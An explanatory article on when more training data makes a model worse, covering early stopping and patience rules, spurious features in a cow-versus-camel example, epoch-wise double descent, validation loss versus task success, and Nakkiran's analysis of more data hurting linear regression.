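# When more training data makes a model worse: bad stopping or the wrong features?

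## What does it mean for a model to get worse with more training data?

A machine learning model is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. More examples usually make the model more accurate on new cases because each one adds some information about the task, but there are exceptions. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed how performance depends on training set size and drew particular attention to cases where performance gets worse as the set grows.

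There are two common explanations. The first is that training ran too long or stopped at the wrong moment. The second is that the model learned a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. Choosing another stopping point takes little work, but correcting a wrong pattern may require different data, so a developer who mistakes one problem for the other can spend a long time adjusting the wrong thing.

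### The basic terms

Suppose a developer wants a program that labels photographs "cow" or "camel". This example is common in the field because, as Bell and Wang (2024) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, cows tend to appear on pasture and camels in desert, so the colour of the ground is often enough to identify the animal.

Suppose the developer gathers 10,000 photographs, each with its correct answer, or label, and splits them at random into a training set of 8,000, a validation set of 1,000 and a test set of 1,000. Each training step takes a small batch of training photographs, measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, or loss. One pass through the training set is an epoch. With batches of 100, one pass takes 80 steps.

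The developer doesn't train the model on the validation set, but uses it to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and may go back to the one with the best validation score. This is called early stopping. The developer uses the test set only at the end, because the best validation score among many checkpoints is partly luck. Since the split is random, the training, validation and test sets all come from the same source. A good test score is therefore evidence that the model will do well on similar photographs, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on other kinds.

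A feature is any property of the input that the model can extract and use, such as a hump, the length of a neck, the texture of a coat or the colour of the ground. A modern neural network's features aren't specified in advance but learned in training, which favours whatever lowers the loss. Suppose 95% of the cows in the developer's collection stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A rule based only on the ground is right 95% of the time on the training, validation and test sets alike. On a dairy farm in dry country, where every animal is a cow on sand, the same rule is wrong every time. The difference between the collection and the farm is called a distribution shift.

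Overfitting is another kind of failure. For example, a model might learn to treat a speck of dust in the corner of one camel photograph as a sign of a camel. This helps only on that photograph, since specks have no regular connection with camels. A model that fits enough accidents of this kind makes more errors on new data, even data from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies rules by which tests they pass. A rule based on specks works on the training set but fails on new data from the same source. A rule based on the ground, which the paper calls a shortcut, passes both tests but fails on systematically different data. A rule based on the animal's shape should pass all three. If all the test data come from the original source, the scores can't distinguish a rule based on the ground from one based on shape.

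Authors disagree on what makes a feature spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal but arises from chance or a common cause, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from this definition. But of the 287 machine learning papers Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 invoked causality. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to unseen data. Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), socially or ethically harmful (80), or unlike anything a human would use (53). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

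A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense but not in the practical one. The tides and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the moon, so neither causes the other, but the link is stable and a program for predicting tides could use it. The practical sense is the relevant one for explaining why a model got worse. In this sense, a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions that matter, and a core feature has a link to the label that holds in all of those conditions. The distinction therefore depends on which conditions matter. A developer whose customers only photograph cows in Irish meadows has little reason to worry if the model relies on grass to recognize cows. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify these conditions, and that no correlation could hold under every possible distribution.

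Relying on a spurious feature is consistent with minimizing the training loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows, for a class of regression models, that doing so can lower error on data from the same source as the training data.

Overtraining means training past the point where the performance of interest is best. In the classical picture, error on new data falls, reaches a minimum and then rises, while error on the training set keeps falling. Amari, Murata and colleagues called this picture folklore in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) describes the same U-shaped curve for language models trained on repeated passes over the data. The rise is usually attributed to overfitting, which concerns what the model fitted rather than when training ended. Whether a model is overtrained depends on the performance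 of interest, since accuracy on cows standing on sand may peak at a different pass from overall accuracy.

The word "overtraining" also has other uses in work on language models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, apply it to training that continues after the model has nearly learned its task. A well-known rule for using a fixed amount of computing power is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the word, with no suggestion of harm, for deliberately training a small model on far more than that, because a small model takes less computing power to run. Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter.

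### What "more data" can mean

"More data" may mean new examples, further use of old ones, or both. Let C(s, t) be the average error on new data from the same source for a model trained for t steps on s distinct examples. The average is over possible training sets of size s and the randomness in training. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, define two curves in this way. Increasing s gives a learning curve, while holding s fixed and increasing t gives a training curve. Many authors call both of them learning curves, and their plots look alike, but Mohr and van Rijn stress the difference. However many steps a training curve covers, the model is learning from the same s examples.

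A learning curve needs a rule for how long to train at each dataset size, and the rule changes the experiment. Suppose a developer doubles the training set from 8,000 photographs to 16,000. If the rule is "ten passes", the number of steps doubles from 800 to 1,600. If the rule is "800 steps", the number of passes drops from ten to five. Two teams could both report that they doubled the data and see opposite results just because they used different rules. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, deal with this problem by fixing the total number of steps, which they call the update budget. With one example per step, a budget of 51,200 covers one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400. Because both runs take the same number of steps, any difference between them comes from trading variety for repetition.

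A training curve shows what happens when a model makes more passes over the same examples, so t grows while s stays fixed. Reports on language models often give a single figure for the amount of training text, which can hide the difference between repeated and new text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) separates the two by counting E passes over D unique tokens as E × D token presentations. Twenty billion tokens of training may therefore be 1 billion unique tokens presented twenty times.

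In one-pass training, each example is used only once. With b examples per step, the number of examples used after t steps is s = b × t, so adding data means adding steps, and vice versa. Pretraining, the first and longest stage in building a language model, has usually been done this way, although *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that a shortage of good human-written text is now pushing developers towards reusing data.

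Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, offer a neat way of relating one-pass training to repeated passes. They pair a model trained on 50,000 images for 100 passes with an otherwise identical one trained on 5 million images in a single pass. Both take the same number of steps. The test error of the model with repeated data then splits into two parts:

error with reuse = error with fresh examples + (error with reuse − error with fresh examples)

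The bracketed term is the error added by repeating data. If error rises late in training on repeated data but not on fresh data, repetition is responsible. If it rises in both cases, something else is the cause.

All of these definitions assume that the extra examples come from the original source, but in practice they often don't. The developer might buy 8,000 more photographs from a travel company, half of them showing camels, all on dunes. The share of camels in the training set that stand on sand then rises from 95% to 97.5%, so the dataset's size and make-up have both changed.

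### Where the decline appears

The most familiar decline is in performance on new data from the same source, which validation and test sets measure. But a model can improve on that data overall while getting worse on a subgroup. *The Clever Hans Mirage* forms groups by combining the label with the spurious attribute, which in the example gives cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand and camels on grass. Suppose further training raises accuracy from 90% to 98% on the two common groups, which make up 95% of the photographs, and lowers it from 70% to 40% on the two rare ones. Overall accuracy rises from 89% to about 95%, but worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group does worst, falls sharply. Shifted data, such as photographs from the dry-country farm, can expose the same weakness because a previously rare group is common there.

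A decline may also stay hidden until someone modifies the model. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a new purpose, or compress it by storing its parameters less precisely. Even if the original model improved until the end of training, it may perform worse after these changes than an earlier checkpoint would. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) named this "catastrophic overtraining", where pretraining beyond some amount lowers performance after later modification.

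The table sets what grew against where the decline appears, and gives the explanation to suspect first.

| What grew | New data, same source | Subgroup or shifted data | After later modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples, under a fixed training rule | Stopping, if the rule no longer suits the larger set | Wrong feature, above all if the new examples strengthened its link to the label | Neither stands out |
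| Passes over the same examples | Stopping | Either, or both | Stopping, though the original model may show no decline |
| Examples and steps together, in one pass | Neither fits well | Wrong feature, with stopping also possible | Stopping, though the original model may show no decline |

In one-pass training, a decline on test data from the same source as the training data is surprising, because training uses each example only once and the model can't fit accidental patterns through repetition. Unsuitable step sizes or a change in the data partway through training are more likely causes. If the number of distinct examples grew, another possible cause is double descent, which doesn't require a misleading feature. In double descent, test error falls, rises near the point where the model can only just fit all its training examples, and then falls again.

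### The explanations as predictions

If the stopping point is at fault, retuning it should restore performance. Let E(s, t) be the error that got worse, for example overall error or error on cows on sand, after training on s examples and stopping at time t. The developer trained on s₁ examples, then on a larger number s₂, and found more errors. The fair comparison is between the lowest E(s₁, t) and the lowest E(s₂, t) over all stopping points. If the second is no higher than the first, the decline came from the choice of stopping point rather than the extra data. If it is higher, the choice of stopping point doesn't fully explain the decline.

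This prediction can distinguish between causes only when the dataset itself grew. If the model got worse from further passes over the same photographs, an earlier checkpoint was better by definition, so going back to it will help whatever the cause.

If the model has learned the wrong features, its errors should concentrate where the spurious feature misleads. It should label cows on sand "camel" and camels on grass "cow", while doing as well as before, or better, on the common groups. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding spurious cues in text classifiers, measures how often a model gives the answer associated with a cue when the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and compares this with how often the model gives the same answer when the cue is absent. The first rate should be higher if the model relies on the cue. Ordinary overfitting does not predict that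 errors will depend on the background in this way. However, cows on sand are also rare in the training set, and a model may do badly on any rare group simply because it has seen few examples. Cows on snow make a useful comparison because they are just as rare but lack the sand associated with camels.

Both predictions can be true at once, because one is about when the model performed best and the other is about which examples it gets wrong. For example, the model might rely about equally on the animal's shape and the ground after five passes, then rely increasingly on the ground. At pass thirty, its errors would be mainly on cows on sand, as the wrong-feature explanation predicts. The checkpoint from pass five would avoid many of those errors, as the stopping explanation predicts.

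## How do validation curves and early stopping decide when to stop training?

A validation curve plots loss or error on the validation set against training time. Early stopping uses this curve to choose a stopping point while training is still running. This is hard because the developer can see only the curve so far, and a rise may be the start of overfitting or a temporary bump.

### The procedure

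In the simplest version, which Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, sets out, the developer checks the validation error every few passes, stops at the first rise and keeps the model from the check before. Real curves are too bumpy for this, so most software adds a setting called patience. Course notes from Duke University define it as a positive whole number p: training stops if the validation measure has not improved in p epochs. The full procedure has four steps:

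1. After each epoch, measure the validation loss.
2. If the loss is the lowest so far, save a checkpoint and set the count of fruitless epochs to zero.
3. Otherwise, add one to the count.
4. When the count reaches the patience, stop training and restore the saved checkpoint.

Here is a run with a patience of 3:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Lowest so far | Fruitless epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
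| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 3 |

Training stops after epoch 6, and the developer gets back the model from epoch 3. The small improvement at epoch 5 doesn't reset the count of epochs without a new lowest loss, because 0.48 is still above the 0.47 reached at epoch 3. If the loss would have dropped to 0.40 at epoch 8, the developer misses that improvement.

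Prechelt shows a small network's validation curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest point came at epoch 205, but a developer who stopped soon after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would have saved most of the training time with a validation error only 1.1% higher.

Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules on 12 problems, in 1,296 training runs. Some rules stop once the validation loss is a set percentage above its lowest value so far. In the run above, 0.49 is 4.3% above 0.47 and 0.50 is 6.4% above it, so a 2% threshold would stop after epoch 4 and a 5% threshold after epoch 6. Other rules wait for several rises in a row, which the dip at epoch 5 would have interrupted. A third kind tolerates a larger rise while the training error is still falling fast, because the validation loss may fall again. The slowest rules gave about 4% lower test error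 than the fastest and took about four times as long. Even the slowest matched the best validation error reached by any of the 14 in only about 80% of runs. On these problems, a poor stopping rule usually raised test error only slightly, but the networks were tiny by modern standards and the largest dataset had 7,200 examples.

### Why stopping early can give a better model

Early stopping is a form of regularisation, which is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. We can see how it works in linear least squares, where algebra gives the exact result of every training step.

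A linear model predicts the label from a weighted sum of the input features. Gradient descent starts with all the weights at zero and repeatedly shifts them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. The inputs can vary in many directions, each a combination of features, and each direction has an eigenvalue λ that measures how much the training examples vary along it. With step size η, every step closes a fraction ηλ of the gap between the current weight in that direction and the weight that fits the training data best. After t steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t of the gap remains, so the model has fitted

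1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

of the direction. With η = 0.1 and t = 50, this is about 0.995 for λ = 1 but only 0.049 for λ = 0.01. The second direction would need about 5,300 steps to catch up.

The delay helps because noise in the labels does the most damage in directions where the examples hardly vary. Two people of nearly the same height give a poor estimate of how weight depends on height, and the same is true here. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, split the expected squared error in each direction into two terms. Their version uses infinitely small steps, and for ordinary steps it becomes

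b²(1 − ηλ)^(2t) + (σ²/n) × (1 − (1 − ηλ)^t)² / λ

where b is the true weight, σ² the variance of the label noise and n the number of examples. The first term is signal that the model hasn't fitted yet, and it shrinks with training. The second is noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. For λ = 0.01, the noise term is about 0.24σ²/n at step 50 and climbs to 100σ²/n if training runs to the end. Stopping at step 50 gives up about 90% of the b² term, so it still beats full training in this direction unless b² is more than about 110σ²/n.

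The best stopping point also depends on the size of the dataset. Doubling n halves the noise term in the formula, which makes it worth training for longer. A developer who tuned the number of steps on 8,000 photographs and kept that number for 16,000 would probably stop too early.

Ridge regression gets a similar effect without stopping early. It adds a penalty of strength α on large weights to the squared error, and so fits a fraction λ/(λ + α) of each direction. Ali and colleagues pair the two methods by setting α to 1 divided by training time, which here is the step size times the number of steps. Fifty steps of size 0.1 therefore correspond to α = 0.2, and 500 steps to α = 0.02. The table gives the fraction of each direction that each method fits.

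| Eigenvalue λ | 50 steps | Ridge, α = 0.2 | 500 steps | Ridge, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.395 | 0.333 | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.394 | 0.333 |

Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression both fit the strong directions first, but gradient descent separates strong from weak more sharply. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected error of early-stopped gradient descent in estimating the weights is never more than 1.69 times that of the matching ridge model, whatever the features and whenever training stops. If the developer tunes both as well as possible, the ratio of their average errors over the possible true weights is between 1 and 1.22.

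The formula depends only on how much the inputs vary along each feature, not on whether the feature is core or spurious. When the colour of the ground varies more across the photographs than the shape of the animal does, the model will have fitted the ground but little of the shape if training stops early.

### Early evidence from large networks

In the 1990s, researchers widely expected that a neural network with far more parameters than training examples would overfit badly. In 2000, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles showed in *Overfitting in Neural Nets* that early stopping largely removes this problem. They trained networks with between 2 and 800 hidden units (up to about 100,000 parameters) on seven problems, including pronouncing English text and steering a vehicle from camera images, using only 100 to 1,000 training examples. The oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three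 of the seven problems, and the difference was so small that it took many repeated runs to confirm. Using a network that was far too large hurt performance less than using one that was slightly too small.

To find out why, they trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units on the pronunciation task and saved the best version of each. Then they trained a network with 800 units and compared its predictions with those of the saved networks after every epoch. Its predictions were closest to those of the 10-unit network at first, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. The large network learned simpler models before complicated ones, so early stopping could halt it at a suitable point.

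Two of their other results limit the conclusion. Some small networks overtrained considerably, so limiting a network's size doesn't remove the need to stop in time. The result also depended on the training method. Conjugate gradient, which is faster than ordinary gradient descent, reached lower training error on a test problem but overfitted more.

They also pointed out that a model can overfit in one region of its inputs while it still underfits in another. They showed this by fitting polynomials to a curve that was gentle on the left and wiggly on the right. The polynomial that fitted the left side well was too simple for the right. If different parts of a task need different amounts of fitting, no single stopping point can be ideal for all of them.

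### When error rises and then falls again

A patience rule relies on the validation error not falling below its earlier minimum once it has risen for long enough. But in epoch-wise double descent, the error falls again with longer training on a fixed dataset, and it may drop below that minimum. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reported this effect in neural networks, along with similar curves as model size grew and cases where more training examples made the model worse.

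An invented example with two directions shows how this can happen. One has λ = 1 and noisy labels, while the other has λ = 0.01 and no noise. Both have a true weight of 1, fitting the first direction completely adds a squared error of 0.5 from noise, and the step size is again 0.1. The formula for the fraction fitted then gives the total squared error in the two weights:

| Step | Fast, noisy direction | Slow, clean direction | Total |
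|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1.40 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

A developer who checks the validation error every ten steps and stops after three checks without improvement (a patience of 3) would stop at step 40 and restore the model from step 10, which has an error of 1.31. Training to step 1,000 would have halved that error. But if the noise were four times as strong, the error would reach a minimum of about 1.66 near step 4, then rise and later fall only to 2.00, so stopping early would be right.

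Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, propose that epochwise double descent occurs when the data contain informative features that the model is slow to learn. Test error first falls as the model learns the fast features, then rises as it fits the noise attached to them, and falls again once the slow features take effect. Their linear model predicts that double descent requires a minimum amount of noise, and that above a second, higher noise level, stopping early still gives lower error than training through the second descent.

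They tested this by training ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving up to 10% of the training images random labels. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training. At the network's standard width, double descent appeared once about 2.5% of the labels were random. Between 2.5% and 5%, the lowest error came at the end of training, so stopping at the first minimum gave a worse model. At 10%, the first minimum was lower. Stopping at the first minimum fails in a fairly narrow band of noise, but a few per cent of wrong labels isn't unusual in real data.

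Stephenson and Lee then tried to remove the second descent. When they kept only the 100 strongest components of the images, which hold 90% of the variation, the second descent disappeared and accuracy dropped. Both results would be expected if the slow features were among the weaker components and carried useful information. In another experiment, they trained the network normally but then replaced the last layer's weights with those that long training would eventually reach, which they calculated with a formula. This also removed double descent, and test error was no higher than under standard training.

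The main rival explanation, from the original OpenAI work, is that error peaks when training has gone on just long enough for the model to fit all its examples. Stephenson and Lee regard their last-layer experiment as a counterexample, since the network could fit the whole training set without that peak. Other work also supports the explanation based on different learning speeds. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* attributes the double descent to parts of the network that learn at different epochs, each with its own U-shaped curve. It finds that adjusting the step sizes so that the curves line up can remove the double descent and make early stopping work considerably better. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) reaches the same conclusion with different mathematics. It also raises the possibility that the fast features alone might bring the training loss to zero, in which case the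 model may take extremely long to learn the slow ones, or never learn them in practice.

None of this identifies the slow features in a real image. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) examined two candidates, shape and texture, in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels and estimated at each epoch how many neurons in its last convolutional layer responded to each feature. Test error fell from epoch 2 to 12, and its correlation with shape bias over that period was 0.90. Error then rose from epoch 12 to 41, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlations with texture bias were about −0.8 in both phases. So the network shifted towards texture as it improved and back towards shape as it got worse, the reverse of what one might expect if shape were the more reliable feature.

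This only weakly supports the slow-feature account. During the second descent, from epoch 41 onwards, the correlation with shape bias was −0.03. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation over the first two phases was only 0.13, and with 60% random labels it changed sign. Iwase and colleagues also found swings in shape and texture bias without added label noise, where test error showed no double descent. The mix of features changes during training, but it doesn't consistently follow test error.

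### When validation loss is the wrong measure

Early stopping can also fail when the validation curve is an ordinary U, if the developer cares about something other than the loss. Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, found this problem in agents for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as cleaning an object and putting it away. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on successful runs by a scripted expert. The validation loss measured how well the model predicted the expert's actions, word by word, in runs outside the training set. They measured task success by how often the agent finished the chore when acting in the simulation itself.

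Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues trained models for 50 epochs and tested a checkpoint every five. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, validation loss reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily, while task success often kept improving until much later. This happened both on new instances of the kinds of chore in the training data and on kinds that weren't in it. The pattern was the same in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where some of the best checkpoints came near the end of the 50 epochs. A patience rule on validation loss would have discarded these models. For their main comparisons, the researchers therefore trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld instead of using loss to decide when to stop.

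Loss can rise even as success improves, because loss also depends on how confident the model is. Cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for language models, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so a single confident mistake can raise it sharply. Suppose a cow-or-camel classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.6 on 80% of photographs and 0.4 on the rest. It is right 80% of the time, with an average loss of 0.59. After more training, it gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on 90% of photographs and 0.001 on the other 10%. It is now right 90% of the time, but its average loss has risen to 0.70.

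*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers a related explanation for multiple-choice tests of language models. The model picks the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so only the comparison between answers matters. If the loss on the right answer rises from 2.0 to 2.4 while the loss on the best wrong answer rises from 2.3 to 3.2, the model has become worse at predicting the text but better at choosing the answer. The paper found that the gap between the losses on right and wrong answers kept widening in models whose validation loss was already rising. On code-writing tests, where the model has to write its own answer, performance did eventually decline, but typically after validation loss had started to rise.

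*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model. Methods with lower validation loss generally had better overall accuracy on five benchmarks, though the two rankings didn't match exactly. Because each model was tested at the checkpoint with its lowest validation loss, this shows that loss is a reasonable guide for comparing training methods. It could still be a poor guide to how long a run should continue after reaching that minimum.

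The obvious remedy is to choose the checkpoint by task success, but this is slower and noisier. ALFWorld's held-out split has 61 chores of the harder kinds, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The agents' success also dropped sharply at some late checkpoints, which is a reason to test several instead of only the last.

### Stopping without a validation set

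A validation set uses labelled examples that could have gone into training, which is a drawback when labels are scarce. In *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025) proposed a stopping signal that needs only the training data.

For each training example, they take the change in the weights that would most reduce the loss on that example. They then measure the cosine of the angle between this change and the current weights. A value near 1 means that the example would push the weights further in the direction they already have, and a negative value means that it would push against them. They combine the values for all the examples into one score:

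gradient-weight alignment = mean alignment / (excess kurtosis + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, and is zero for a bell curve. If the mean alignment is 0.12, the score is 0.10 when the excess kurtosis is zero and 0.05 when it is 1.2. The score falls when a few unusual examples pull strongly in their own directions, which may be a sign that the model is memorising them.

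To keep the method fast, Hölzl and colleagues use only the last layer of the network and collect the values during training. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, this added about 2.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 16 seconds to evaluate a validation set made from 1% of the data. They ignore the first 10% of training and choose the point where the score is highest. The table shows the resulting test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for two kinds of image classifier.

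| Network and training data | 10% validation set | 1% validation set | Gradient-weight alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 9% wrong labels | 78.31 | 78.70 | 78.93 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 9% wrong labels | 85.33 | 86.05 | 86.08 |
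| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 |

Gradient-weight alignment came first in four of the eight rows, and the 1% validation set came first in the other four. Most of the differences are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, which was often around one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Part of the method's advantage over the 10% validation set may come from the extra training data rather than a better stopping point. These results suggest that gradient-weight alignment does about as well as a validation set on these tasks, with fewer resources.

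Fine-tuning needs a different rule because a pre-trained network starts with high alignment, which dips as the network adapts to the new data and then recovers. Choosing the overall maximum might therefore select a point before the network had learned much. Hölzl and colleagues instead choose the highest point after the dip. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs, this gave 73.73% accuracy, compared with 72.87% using a 10% validation set and 73.65% using a 1% set. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the 1% set was slightly better, at 58.86% compared with 58.78%. They tested only image classifiers, so we don't know whether the score would work for language models.

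The individual alignment values can also help find bad labels. In the version of CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, nearly all the examples with negative alignment were mislabelled. But a correctly labelled cow on sand could also get a negative value if the model relied on the ground, because it would push the model away from what it learns from most of the other photographs. The score comes entirely from the training data, so it could look good while the model learns to recognise grass, just as results on a validation set that shares the spurious feature could.

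## Can more data hurt when the data contain nothing misleading?

More data can hurt even when every example comes from the right source and none of the features is spurious. The harm comes from label noise and is greatest when the model can only just fit all its training examples. This is clearest in linear regression because we can calculate the expected error for any number of examples.

In the Alignment Newsletter (2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a small example with only two weights. Both true weights are 1, so the correct label is the sum of the two inputs. One training example has inputs (−1, 3), and noise changes its label from 2 to 3. The other has inputs (0, 1), and noise changes its label from 1 to 0. The only weights that fit both labels exactly are −3 and 0, and their squared distance from the true weights is 17.

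If the developer had only the first example, many pairs of weights would fit it, and gradient descent starting from zero would find the pair with the smallest sum of squares, −0.3 and 0.9. That pair's squared distance from the true weights is 1.7. The second example made the error ten times as large, although it came from the same source as the first and its label was off by the same amount.

### The error as the dataset grows

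Nakkiran (2019) analyzed the general case in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. The model has d inputs, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their true weights, β, plus noise with variance σ². A developer trains the model on n examples by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero and continuing until the training error stops falling. The excess risk is the expected squared error on new data beyond the unavoidable σ². Here it equals the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

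When n is smaller than d, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay within the n dimensions that those inputs span. The model therefore learns nothing about the part of β outside those dimensions. Since the inputs point in random directions, they cover on average a fraction n/d of β's squared length, ‖β‖². The missing signal is the rest, and it shrinks with every new example. The model also fits the noise in the labels, which adds an error at right angles to the missing signal, so the two squared errors add up:

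excess risk ≈ (1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n)

The second term grows because each new example is harder to fit than the last. A new input has a squared length of about d, but most of it lies in the n dimensions that the earlier inputs already span, leaving only about d − n in a new direction. To fit the new label without disturbing the old ones, gradient descent must end at weights that differ from the previous solution only along this new direction. The less the input extends in that direction, the more the weights must change to correct the prediction.

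Let σ²T be the squared error from noise the model has already fitted. On a new example, the average squared gap between label and prediction due to noise is σ²(1 + T), where σ² comes from the new label and σ²T from errors already in the weights. The model closes that gap along a direction of squared length d − n, which adds σ²(1 + T)/(d − n) to the error. T therefore grows by (1 + T)/(d − n) with each example, and for large d this gives T ≈ n/(d − n), as in the formula.

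Once n is larger than d, the model can no longer fit every label exactly. No signal is missing, and the excess risk is about σ²d/(n − d), which falls as n grows. The table shows the result for 1,000 weights, with σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1.

| Examples (n) | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
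| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 500 examples, adding one more reduces the error from missing signal by 0.001 and increases the error from noise by only 0.00004. With 990 examples, the reduction is the same, but the error from noise grows by about 0.1. The model trained on 990 examples is no better than one with all its weights at zero.

Before the peak, the error is lowest at n = d(1 − σ/‖β‖), or 900 examples here, and it doesn't return to that level until about 1,053. Without noise, the second term vanishes and every example helps. If the noise is as large as the signal (σ = ‖β‖), the error rises from the start until n reaches d.

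Suppose a developer had 900 examples and collected 90 more. The error would jump from 0.19 to 1.00, and the developer might spend days looking for a fault in the new batch, even though it had none. Dropping a random 90 of the 990 examples, whether old or new, would bring the average error back to 0.19.

### Why the data matrix becomes fragile

We can also explain the peak through the data matrix, which has one training example per row. For each direction that the inputs span, let s be the sum of the squared inputs along it, which equals n times the eigenvalue for that direction. Fitting all the noise in that direction adds σ²/s to the error, by the formula in the previous section. A matrix is ill-conditioned when s is far smaller in some directions than in others.

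With 1,000 weights and fewer than 1,000 examples, s averages about 1,000. The smallest s is about 86 with 500 examples, about 3 with 900 and less than 0.1 with 990. Each of the last few examples adds a new direction, but extends so little into it that a little label noise produces a large error in the weights. With many more examples than weights, every direction again has plenty of data.

These small values can also make the error vary a lot between datasets of the same size. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) shows that without a penalty on large weights, the risk depends on the sum of the values' inverses, so a few small values can account for most of the risk in the worst cases. A fixed ridge penalty keeps the corresponding terms bounded.

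### The threshold in neural networks

In linear regression, the interpolation threshold is where the number of examples equals the number of weights. Neural networks have no such simple rule, because the number of examples a network can fit also depends on how long it trains and how hard the labels are to learn. *Deep double descent*, by Nakkiran and colleagues, therefore defines a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero, usually at most 10%.

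"Deep Double Descent" hypothesizes that making a model larger or training it longer lowers test error when the model's effective complexity is well above or well below the number of examples. When the two are about equal, in what the paper calls the critical region, the same change may raise or lower test error. Adding examples can move a model into this region, because a network that easily fitted its old dataset may only just fit the larger one. The paper acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the 10% training-error cutoff used to define effective complexity, and that what sets the width of the critical region isn't fully understood. A developer can therefore use the hypothesis to judge roughly when more data might hurt, but not to predict exactly how many examples will raise test error.

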